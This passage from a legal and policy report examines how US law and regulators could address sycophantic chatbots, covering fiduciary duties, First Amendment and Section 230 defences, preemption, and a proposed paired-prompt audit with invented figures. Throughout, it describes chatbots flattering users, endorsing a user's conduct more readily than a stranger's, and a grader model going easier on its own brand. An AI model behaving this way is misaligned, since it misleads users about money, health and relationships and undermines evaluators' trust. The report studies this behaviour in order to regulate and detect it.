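A state can also let an AI take on a licensed role and monitor it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) has a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, under a law that lets the office temporarily relax rules for companies that accept conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the AI's task as renewing routine prescriptions according to guidelines.

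Supervision loosens as the pilot proceeds. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits firm, says a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after it is made. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. When a letter urged the state to suspend the programme, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied in April that a physician was still checking every refill.

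Patients who ask for a renewal usually want it approved, so a system biased towards pleasing users would approve too many. Utah could detect this because, in the first phase, Doctronic must report each month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, and what the supervising physician decided. If the AI approved 240 of 250 requests and the physician reversed 30 of those approvals, the state would have direct evidence of a bias towards approval before it relaxed the checks. No regulator has comparable figures for the advice that general chatbots give.

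The model would be hard to extend to most flattering advice. Prescription renewals follow written guidelines, and a profession exists to check them, but there are no written guidelines for assessing a café, and no state licenses people to do it.

### Information fiduciaries

All the duties described so far depend on the adviser belonging to a recognised profession. Some legal scholars would instead impose a duty on technology companies because people trust them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, set out the idea in a 2016 article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*. Patients and clients have to reveal sensitive information to doctors and lawyers and can't easily judge their work, so they depend on their good faith. Balkin argued that users depend on large online services in a similar way, so the companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These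 duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still make money from its users, but it could not win their trust and then work against them.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that companies should not process people's data or design their products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because this duty covers design, it would probably also cover how a model is trained.

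Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main objection was that it would divide directors' loyalty, since directors of an American corporation already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by holding users' attention and collecting their data, they argued, its directors cannot serve users' interests without giving up much of the profit they owe to shareholders. Khan and Pozen also doubted the comparison with doctors, who don't normally earn their income by exploiting their patients' weaknesses. They feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make dominant companies look respectable and draw attention away from stronger remedies, such as breaking them up.

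Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must already obey laws that cost shareholders money. A duty to users would be another such law, meant to make companies change a business model that depends on betraying trust. He thought a legislature could pass it alongside stronger competition law.

The reply seems right about corporate law, since no shareholder can successfully sue directors for declining to break a statute. Khan and Pozen's practical worry is harder to dismiss, because a court would still have to decide how much profit-seeking a loyal company may do. That decision is somewhat easier for chatbots than for social media, because a company that charges a subscription can earn money by giving good advice, as an accountant does. Its interests conflict with its users' interests only to the extent that flattery brings users back and candour drives them away.

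Congress has considered a version of the idea in the Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in 2018 and which never became law. The bill would have barred online services from using people's identifying data to benefit themselves at those people's expense if this would foreseeably cause material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive. Because this duty covers only the use of data, it would not apply to a chatbot that flattered every user equally and remembered nothing about them. It might apply to one that draws on a stored profile, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile made models more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

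### Whether loyalty means candour

A company could accept a duty of loyalty and argue that flattery satisfies it, because users ask for encouragement, prefer the chatbot that provides it and keep coming back. By the same reasoning, a company that lectures users who wanted support would be disloyal.

Professional rules offer a solution because they separate the decision from the advice. Another of the American Bar Association's model rules lets the client decide the objectives of the representation, while Rule 2.1 requires the lawyer to be candid about the merits. Within limits, a client may insist on a weak lawsuit, and the lawyer can pursue it energetically after saying that it is weak. Under the same approach, the user would still decide about the café, but the chatbot would have to mention the rent. It could then help cheerfully with the menu.

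An investment adviser's client can consent to a disclosed conflict of interest but can't waive the adviser's fiduciary duty entirely. Under a similar rule, a chatbot user could choose encouragement over criticism without giving up all right to candid advice.

A strict duty of loyalty also covers only part of the problem. A company that knowingly makes its chatbot less candid so that users return has put its own interests first, but accidental flattery is closer to carelessness than to betrayal. A law that imposed only a duty of loyalty would revive the dispute over whether flattery is a design choice or a by-product. Adding a duty of care would make that question less important.

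### The café, the medication and the quarrel

In the café example, the user is risking $40,000 on business advice, which anyone can give without a licence. The rules for investment advisers apply to securities, and buying equipment to run your own café isn't buying a security, because the profits depend mainly on your own work. But if the savings were in a stock fund and the chatbot encouraged the user to sell shares in the fund, it would be giving personalised advice about selling a security. The Investment Advisers Act might then cover the advice to sell, but not the opinion that the café was a good idea.

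The medication example clearly falls within a doctor's duties but just outside those that apply to a general chatbot. A clinic that put the same chatbot on its website would face much greater legal risk. The user would be its patient, and a reasonable clinician would have asked which drug it was and warned of the risks of stopping. The clinic could hardly defend itself by saying that the chatbot's reply was meant to be supportive. Some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, so a patient could probably find an expert to testify that praise without a warning fell below the standard of care.

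Friends, relatives and newspaper columnists are all free to give advice about a quarrel between sisters, and legislators have mostly not wanted to regulate them. Illinois, for instance, exempts religious counselling and peer support from its therapy law. A human therapist would be wary of endorsing a permanent break after hearing one side, but the user in the quarrel hasn't asked for treatment, and the chatbot hasn't offered any. A lawyer's duty of candour would apply if the sisters were fighting over an inheritance and the user had hired a lawyer. The existing duties don't cover advice that involves no legal dispute, illness or investment.

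A duty based on trust could cover the quarrel with the sister, since it would not depend on the subject of the conversation. But it would be owed to the user, not the sister, and a loyal adviser is allowed to take sides. Cutting off contact may even be the right decision. Loyalty would plausibly require the chatbot to tell the user that it has heard only one account, and to ask what the sister would say.

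## Free speech, platform immunity and federal preemption

Even a well-proven claim about flattering advice will fail if the Constitution protects what the chatbot said, a federal statute makes the company immune, or federal law overrides the state law the company broke. The constitutional defence is the most serious threat to enforcers, but it works much better against some rules than others.

### Advertisements and answers

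The First Amendment gives advertising, which lawyers call commercial speech, less protection than most other speech. Szóka and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's definition of commercial speech as speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction". The government may ban misleading advertising. It may also restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary.

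The café chatbot's praise proposes no transaction, so a court that treated it as speech at all would probably give it full protection. A law that restricts such speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A statement also does not lose protection merely because it is false. ICLE cites *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which a man lied at a public meeting about receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime.

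Some replies may also be advertisements. A court could treat ChatGPT's alleged remark that Allan Brooks needed the paid version as a sales pitch, even if the surrounding praise was not one. Szóka and colleagues accept that a chatbot may deceive users if it recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest.

ICLE thinks deception claims are legally safer for the FTC than unfairness claims, because an unfairness claim over inaccurate answers would treat the speech itself as the injury. A careful enforcer would allege lost savings or illness instead, but the company would still argue that the government was punishing speech, because users suffer those losses by believing what the chatbot wrote. In a deception case, the enforcer can largely avoid this argument by challenging only the company's advertisements.

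### Encyclopaedias and health books

Szóka and colleagues doubt that the FTC can police even advertisements for a chatbot if doing so requires judging the chatbot's answers. They point out that encyclopaedia publishers have long made grand promises. In 1910 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* offered readers the sum of human knowledge, and in 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised complete impartiality. The FTC sued these publishers over their sales practices, but never over whether their articles were accurate or fair. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not have done so without evaluating the news itself.

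The FTC has sometimes challenged advertisements for health books. In *Rodale Press* (1967), it objected to advertisements implying that readers of a health encyclopaedia could prevent most diseases. The agency said it was judging the advertisements, not the book. The case is a weak precedent because a federal appeals court later set the order aside, finding that the FTC had changed its theory without giving the publisher proper notice.

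In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), Agora had sold a book describing a programme for people with type 2 diabetes. A federal court in Maryland declined to decide whether the programme worked, since Agora sold no treatment and the FTC had not shown that its medical claims were patently false. But the court found two misrepresentations in the advertising. Agora had said the programme had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. It had also said scientists had proved the programme could reverse diabetes in 28 days, but there was no evidence of any such test.

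The court only had to compare the book with the advertisement to reach the finding about diet, without deciding whether the dietary advice was sound. A paired test would likewise let the FTC check an advertised claim that a chatbot gives everyone the same verdict, without judging the merits of business plans.

If the company has made no such promise, an enforcer would have to argue that the case is about the company's aim in training the chatbot, not about any opinion the chatbot expresses. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) reject this distinction. They argue that choosing a model's training data and what to optimise it for is itself expression, so ordering a company to change those choices would restrict its speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies similar reasoning to flattery, calling OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4o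 less sycophantic "a subjective editorial decision".

The term "editorial judgment" fits OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version better than its launch. OpenAI chose to remove the flattery, but by its own account it had not set out to create it, and a company can't easily claim editorial judgment over a trait that nobody there chose.

### What *Moody* left open

The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) is the main authority on editorial judgment by algorithm. It concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A state may not interfere with those choices to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. ICLE argues that AI companies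 do something similar when they choose training material and set policies for their models' answers.

The Court did not settle how far this reasoning extends to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* reads a footnote in the majority opinion as leaving out algorithms that rank posts for reasons unrelated to a platform's community rules. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted that the First Amendment protects an algorithm that carries out its makers' decisions, such as removing posts about a particular candidate. But she also asked about an algorithm that "just presents automatically to each user" whatever it predicts that user will like, The Nation (2024) reports. She also distinguished platforms that leave a language model to determine what is hateful, according to AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett*. Three other justices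 raised the question of AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*.

Barrett's question fits flattery quite well. If a chatbot tells people what they like to hear because it was trained on users' ratings, nobody at the company has formed a view of the café plan. The question already mattered in September 2025, when the Ninth Circuit declined to block most of a California law on personalised feeds for children, partly because the trade group challenging it had not shown that such feeds are generally expressive.

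A company would also have trouble reconciling its defences, because its constitutional argument is stronger if it chose an encouraging style on purpose, while its defence to a deception claim is stronger if the flattery was an accidental by-product of training. Its lawyers may argue both in the alternative, but its internal records are unlikely to support both.

The company still has two good arguments. First, a chatbot writes sentences, which look like speech whoever or whatever composed them, whereas a feed only ranks posts. Second, users have their own right to receive information, which the company could assert for them, as in *Garcia*. That right does not depend on what the speaker intended. Some users want encouragement, so a law that let them choose it would be easier to defend than one that forbade it.

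### Professional advice after *Chiles*

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for states to regulate a chatbot's advice the way they have long regulated what doctors and therapists do. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The law forbade her to help a young client try to change their sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed her to offer acceptance and support.

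The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to her conversations. Calling talk "treatment" did not make it conduct, and holding a licence did not reduce her right to speak. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply much stricter scrutiny, rather than striking the law down itself.

The Court distinguished several older kinds of regulation from Colorado's law. Licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications, not their opinions. That should help Illinois, whose law requires a licensed professional to conduct therapy, more than it would help a state that dictated what a therapy chatbot may say. Malpractice suits differ because the patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves room for protected speech. A negligence suit by the injured medication user would require the same proof,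 but a fine for every flattering reply would not.

The Bloomberg Government opinion column *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts many challenges to limits on what professionals may tell patients and clients. Chatbot companies could bring similar challenges, but they would first have to show that a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection as a counsellor's.

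### Whether a rule against excessive agreement takes sides

A state might forbid chatbots to endorse a user's decision to stop taking prescribed medication but let them oppose it. Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* suggests that a court would see this rule as favouring one side of an argument, even though the state's interest in patients' health is strong. She imagined the "mirror image" of Colorado's law, which would stop therapists from affirming a young client's identity, and wrote that the First Amendment would apply in the same way.

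A general ban on excessive agreement would still discriminate by viewpoint, because in each conversation the chatbot could disagree freely but would risk a penalty for agreeing. The ban looks more neutral because it would apply to socialists and conservatives alike, and to users convinced that the café will fail as well as those convinced it will succeed. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), where the government argued that a federal ban on registering disparaging trademarks protected every group equally. The Court held that the ban discriminated by viewpoint anyway, because it allowed praise and forbade insults. A ban on excessive agreement would have the same problem in reverse. An official would also have to decide how much agreement is excessive, and for a question like the quarrel between the sisters, that decision would be the official's own moral opinion.

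A rule requiring consistency would be easier to defend because it would favour neither praise nor criticism. A chatbot could call the café plan brilliant or hopeless, as long as it would say the same if a stranger had written the plan. But officials would still have to read the answers to apply the rule, so a court could treat it as a content-based restriction and apply strict scrutiny. Kagan suggested that courts may relax that scrutiny for viewpoint-neutral rules on medical advice if the rules pose no real risk of censorship. However, only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined her opinion, and advice about a café is not medical advice.

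A legislature could regulate a chatbot's training instead of its answers, for instance by forbidding companies to reward a model for users' approval or return visits. In *Chiles*, the Court gave the example of a ban on outdoor fires, which can lawfully stop someone from burning a flag because it applies whatever the message. A ban on training with users' approval ratings would likewise apply whatever the chatbot said. A company would answer that the state's whole purpose was to change what the chatbot says. It could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

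### Compelled disclosure

A law that makes a company speak also raises a First Amendment question. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend this rule to a California law that required certain pregnancy centres to tell clients about state services that included abortion.

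Szóka and colleagues object that the disclosures the FTC's draft suggests would force companies to disparage their own products on a matter of opinion. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories cite a 2015 federal appeals court decision that barred regulators from making companies report that their products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that fund wars. The groups are more hopeful about requiring companies to publish system prompts. These prompts already exist, so companies would not have to write a statement or take a position.

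A required notice about flattery would be easier to defend if it reported a test result, such as "in our tests, this chatbot rated plans more highly when told that the user wrote them," than if it made an accusation the company would dispute, such as "this chatbot puts your approval ahead of the truth." Even the notice reporting a result may go too far if the law also dictates a disputed test. A state that instead required companies to explain how they define sycophancy would face *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech.

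Enforcers have more freedom after proving deception. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Listerine's maker to state in its advertising that the mouthwash would not prevent colds. A company that falsely advertised its advice as candid could face a similar order, and one that signed a consent order would normally give up its right to challenge the terms.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a restaurant reviewer lies on a website, the restaurant can sue the reviewer but usually not the site. The immunity also blocks most state claims that are inconsistent with it and has no exception for the FTC.

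Section 230's immunity for other people's content fits generated answers poorly because nobody else wrote them. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. The company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and that the café user supplied the plan. But the user did not supply the praise, and no author in the training data called this plan carefully thought through. In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In a case about flattery, the unlawful part would be the praise, which came from the chatbot.

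No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot composes. The *Garcia* ruling did not involve the issue. The nearest statement from the Supreme Court is a remark by Justice Neil Gorsuch during a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations. He suggested that the immunity would not cover an AI that generates poetry or polemics, but the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute.

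Two related rulings also favour plaintiffs. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the company's design rather than anyone's post. A suit that treats a model's tendency to agree as a design defect could rely on the same reasoning. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore outside Section 230. If a chatbot company claims its answers as protected expression, a court could likewise hold that Section 230 does not cover them.

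Section 230 immunity is stronger when the words come from someone else. It might protect a company whose chatbot merely quotes a web page praising cafés as investments. It might also protect a small business that puts another company's chatbot on its website, since the developer's model writes the replies. The business would weaken that defence if it had told the chatbot to encourage every customer. Section 230 would not protect a company's own advertisements in any of these cases.

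### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. In December 2025, President Trump directed the FTC in Executive Order 14365 to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC said in its July draft that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme.

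The FTC's example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The agency feared that companies would make their systems less accurate to avoid liability for disparate impact (decisions that disadvantage one group, even unintentionally), according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The example was already out of date because Colorado had repealed the rules in question, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

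ICLE favours a uniform national policy on AI, but still finds that no established form of preemption fits the FTC's argument:

- Congress can take over a whole field of regulation, as it did with interstate natural gas. It has never done so with consumer protection, where state and federal law have long operated together.
- A company may be unable to obey both laws. Federal rules, for example, stopped makers of generic drugs from adding the warnings that state law demanded. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.
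- A state law may obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. ICLE thinks Section 5 is too broadly worded, and depends too much on the facts of each case, to support that claim here.

Public Knowledge and its co-signatories add that a policy statement lacks the force of law. They cite a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against the cable company Comcast because the commission had relied on its own policy statement instead of a power Congress had given it. They also note that another part of the executive order calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which suggests that the order's drafters knew the FTC could not override them alone. The FTC also has a political reason for caution. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Congress responded by curbing its powers, as Techdirt's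 *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes.

Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, most rules against flattery would survive. A state that required the café chatbot to mention the missing rent would make its advice more accurate. A conflict is easier to imagine if a state required chatbots to reassure distressed users and a company complied by hiding unwelcome facts. General laws on negligence and unfair practices don't require a chatbot to alter a truthful answer.

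Congress could change this by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted the national framework that the executive order requested, and no court appears to have adopted the FTC's theory. Under the order, the proposed legislation should not preempt state child safety laws, so its passage would put rules protecting adults from flattery at greater risk.

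### Which rules are most exposed

The list below ranks the rules from easiest to hardest to defend. The ranking depends mostly on the First Amendment, because Section 230 and preemption threaten few of these rules under current law.

| Rule or claim | Exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on false advertising claims that a test can check | Very low | Reaches only companies that make such claims |
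| Compensation for a proven injury | Fairly low | The company may say that the plaintiff is suing over an idea |
| A duty to publish existing facts, such as system prompts | Fairly low | Courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends |
| A ban on rewarding models for approval or return visits | Moderate | The company may call its training choices editorial |
| A duty to give the same verdict whoever asks | Moderate | Officials must examine what the chatbot says |
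| A duty to warn users that the company values approval over truth | High | Forces the company to endorse a disputed criticism |
| A ban on excessive praise or agreement | High | Vague, and penalises only one side of each exchange |
| A list of views that a chatbot may not endorse | Very high | Discriminates openly by viewpoint |

A rule's chance of surviving a free speech challenge could depend on its details. California's SB 1119 defines excessive sycophancy so vaguely that it may be one of the harder rules to defend. But the bill covers only children's chatbots, and courts accept that protecting children is a compelling interest. The state would still have to show that a narrower rule would not work. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the evidence of harm was weak.

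## Audits a regulator could demand

A regulator can make a company reveal how it trained and tested a chatbot without first proving that the company broke any law. But the regulator usually needs a settlement, a court judgment or a statute to make the company change the chatbot or pay for regular audits.

### Powers to obtain evidence

In consumer protection investigations, the FTC obtains documents and testimony mainly through civil investigative demands, which news reports often call subpoenas. According to the FTC, a company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it.

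Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands OpenAI and Anthropic received in October 2026 were each more than 50 pages long. The demands also covered marketing materials, which, in a deception case about flattery, would help show what the company had led users to expect.

The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act for its September 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots. That section lets it order companies to file written reports even if it doesn't suspect them of any violation. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines companion chatbots broadly enough to include a program that offers social or professional advice. Companies had 45 days to reply, and an official of each company had to swear to the answers.

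Many of the records the FTC requested would be useful in a case about flattery. It asked how companies trained and tested their models, what standards a version had to meet before release, and who approved it. It asked for research on what makes users chat longer or more often, including A/B tests. It also asked which measures against harm each company had considered, and why it had rejected any of them. If a company had tested an instruction that reduced flattery and dropped it because users came back less often, the company would have to disclose that to answer truthfully.

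State attorneys general can issue similar demands, though California's complaint against OpenAI suggests that getting a full reply can take time.

### Powers to impose duties

To make a company's chatbot more candid, the FTC needs a consent order, an administrative order or a court injunction, because none of these investigative powers lets it order the change. It can also write a rule for a whole industry, but only if it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and it must hold hearings that allow some cross-examination. The rule must also define the forbidden practice specifically, which would be difficult for sycophancy.

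A legislature can require audits without proving wrongdoing. Florida's attorney general wants a law that would impose a monitor on technology companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Such a law would cover little of the flattery described here, since praising a bad business plan, for example, is not a crime.

### Why "do not be sycophantic" is too vague to order

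LabMD was a laboratory that tested patients for cancer. Someone had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, exposing a file of personal information about 9,300 people. The FTC found LabMD's data security unfair and ordered it to maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order.

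The court's opinion in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018) describes what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce its order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD has left out some safeguard, x. Its expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them. If the judge requires x anyway, the FTC can return to ask for y and then z, until the court is managing the company's security. At the time, a company that disobeyed an FTC order faced penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation or each day, so the court held that an order must state clearly what it forbids.

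An order not to be sycophantic would have the same problem. The FTC's expert could say that the café reply is flattery because it leaves out the rent, and the company's expert could call the omission an ordinary mistake. Ye and colleagues found this much disagreement among real experts in their survey.

The court also gave an example of an order that would have worked, which was to stop LabMD's employees from being able to install unauthorised programs. An order about flattery could be similarly specific. For example, it could forbid a company to:

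- advertise its chatbot's assessments as impartial unless a specified test supports the claim;
- train a model on users' approval ratings unless it runs that test before release;
- release a version that endorses users' conduct more than five percentage points more often than it endorses the same conduct by strangers.

A judge could check each of these against a document or a number. Unless the company had agreed to it in a consent order, the last would be the most open to a free speech challenge, because it depends on the chatbot's opinions.

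*LabMD* binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's data-security settlements used similar wording, which put them in doubt too. The firm suggested the FTC might need to base future orders on specific deficiencies found in its investigations, and the agency's later orders have been more detailed. In a flattery case, investigators should therefore find out what the company did, such as rewarding thumbs-up ratings without testing for sycophancy, before anyone drafts an order.

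### Audit duties that already exist

The order against LabMD would also have required outside assessments, which are a standard part of FTC data-security and privacy orders. An independent professional would have assessed the first 180 days and then every two-year period for 20 years. The assessor would have had to certify that the programme gave "reasonable assurance" of security, and so would have used one vague standard to test compliance with another. The FTC's 2011 order against Google and 2012 order against Facebook also required privacy assessments every two years for 20 years.

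The European Union and Illinois require audits by law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois law to the EU's Digital Services Act because both require companies to undergo outside checks, not just describe their own precautions.

| Source of the duty | Who must have an audit | What the auditor checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC privacy and data-security orders | A company under an order | Whether its privacy or security programme works | Usually every two years |
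| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Compliance with the act, including duties to assess and reduce serious risks to the public | At least yearly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest AI models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance with the act and with the developer's own safety framework | Yearly from 2028 |

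The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering flattery, because the risks it lists include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. But it was written for services that host or search other people's content, and it is less clear that it covers a chatbot's own advice.

Illinois's audits will not cover flattery. The Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If a chatbot encouraged 1,000 patients to stop their medication in separate conversations, the harm would not meet this definition.

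The Illinois law is still a useful model for how an audit could work. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that auditors must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance.

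All three kinds of audit mainly examine how a company manages risk. A company could keep excellent records, follow all its own procedures and still sell a chatbot that praises every business plan, so an audit of flattery would also have to test the chatbot.

### A feasible audit in six steps

1. **Sample real topics.** The company draws a random sample of conversations in which users asked for advice and counts how many concern money, health, relationships and so on. The auditor writes new scenarios in the same proportions, plus extra ones on dangerous subjects such as stopping medication, and reports those separately. The mix matters because flattery varies by topic, and Anthropic's count found much more of it in conversations about relationships.

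2. **Write matched prompts.** Each scenario becomes a paired test. The user says "I wrote this plan for a café" in one version and credits a stranger in the other, and both end with the same question, such as whether the plan is ready for investment. Before the test, several people read each pair and reject any in which the change of person also changes a relevant fact.

3. **Fix the grading rule.** The auditor writes down what counts as an endorsement, how to treat a mixed reply, and how many pairs to run, then gives this plan to the regulator before seeing any results. Otherwise, either side could choose the definition that suited it afterwards. Graders should not know whose conduct a reply is about, so the auditor first replaces words such as "you" and "she" with neutral ones. If a program does the grading, it should come from another company. Kran and colleagues found that a Gemini grader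 judged Gemini models' promotion of their own brand less harshly than other graders did.

4. **Test the product people use.** Kran and colleagues could not systematically test finished chatbot products, because companies keep their system prompts private and those prompts affect the replies. An auditor with legal authority could use ordinary consumer accounts and require the company to record which model and instructions produced each reply. Some accounts should be new and others should have weeks of stored history. The auditor should also ask the same question at the start of a conversation and after 20 or 50 messages, since most failures in the FIGS benchmark came after the first reply.

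5. **Compare with human advisers.** Small-business advisers assess the café plans and pharmacists answer the medication questions. Each adviser sees only one version of a scenario, because people flatter too and the auditor needs to know by how much. If the advisers' verdicts also favoured the person asking by five points, a chatbot with an 18-point gap would exceed the human level by 13.

6. **Repeat after each update.** OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 lasted only a few days, so a yearly audit would probably have missed it. A shorter test should precede every change to the model, its system prompt or its memory, with the full audit once a year. Illinois has a similar trigger for paperwork. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

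Three former officials of the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau support some of these ideas. In proposals published by Georgetown Law (2025), they want companies to compare short and long memory in controlled experiments and to measure how session length affects flattery. They also criticise OpenAI for reporting safety figures that it selected itself and that it warned might not be comparable with later figures. Fixing the grading rule in advance would prevent this, provided the auditor also reran old questions whenever the rule changed.

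### What the company's records would add

A test can show that a chatbot favours its users but not why. The company's records could show whether it rewarded the chatbot for users' approval or return visits, how much weight it gave each, and what it told raters to look for. Officials at Georgetown Law also propose checking training data for rewards for flattery. This could reveal a cause the company had not noticed, such as sample answers copied from an older, flattering chatbot.

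If a launch review showed that a company rejected a more candid version of its chatbot because an A/B test found that it reduced weekly visits by 2%, the review would be strong evidence that the company had put return visits ahead of candour. It would be much weaker evidence if it also recorded that the candid version had upset distressed users.

Complaints are a poor measure of how common flattery is, but they can show when the company first learned of a problem. The FTC's order also covers concerns that employees raised. These may be more revealing, because employees can compare versions of the chatbot and users usually can't.

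### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs 400 matched pairs about people's conduct, such as cutting off a relative or leaving a job without notice. The table gives invented results.

| | Endorses the stranger's conduct | Does not endorse the stranger's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorses the user's conduct** | 160 pairs | 96 pairs |
| **Does not endorse the user's conduct** | 24 pairs | 120 pairs |

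The chatbot endorsed the user's conduct in 256 of the 400 pairs, or 64%, and the stranger's identical conduct in 184, or 46%. The gap is 18 percentage points. It depends only on the pairs in which the verdict changed:

(96 − 24) / 400 = 0.18

Another 400 pairs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, is:

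√(96 + 24 − 72²/400) / 400 = √107.04 / 400 ≈ 0.026

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.026 ≈ 0.13 to 0.23

The real gap for scenarios like these is therefore probably between 13 and 23 points.

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary somewhat, which may partly explain the 24 pairs that favoured the stranger. But random variation should favour the user about as often as the stranger, splitting the 120 changed verdicts roughly 60 to 60. A split as uneven as 96 to 24 would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. The auditor changed only whose conduct it was, so that change must have caused the difference.

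This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had written only 40 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, results within a scenario would tend to agree, so the 400 pairs would contain less information than 400 independent ones. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between rewordings, the interval would widen to about 8 to 28 points.

The gap shows that the chatbot treats users differently from strangers, but not which verdict was right. In the 96 pairs, the chatbot may have excused bad conduct by users, or it may have been too hard on strangers who had done nothing wrong, and either would produce the same gap. The human advisers' answers could help distinguish the two, at least where the advisers largely agreed.

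The gap also doesn't prove that anyone was injured, because no real users took part in the test. The result would therefore help the FTC more in a deception case than in an unfairness case.

### Where to set the pass mark

No one yet knows how large a gap has to be before it harms users, so any pass mark would be partly arbitrary. A regulator could start by basing the pass mark on the gap among human advisers, or require each new version to do no worse than the last. The second option is easier to apply, but it would let a company that started with a very flattering chatbot keep it that flattering.

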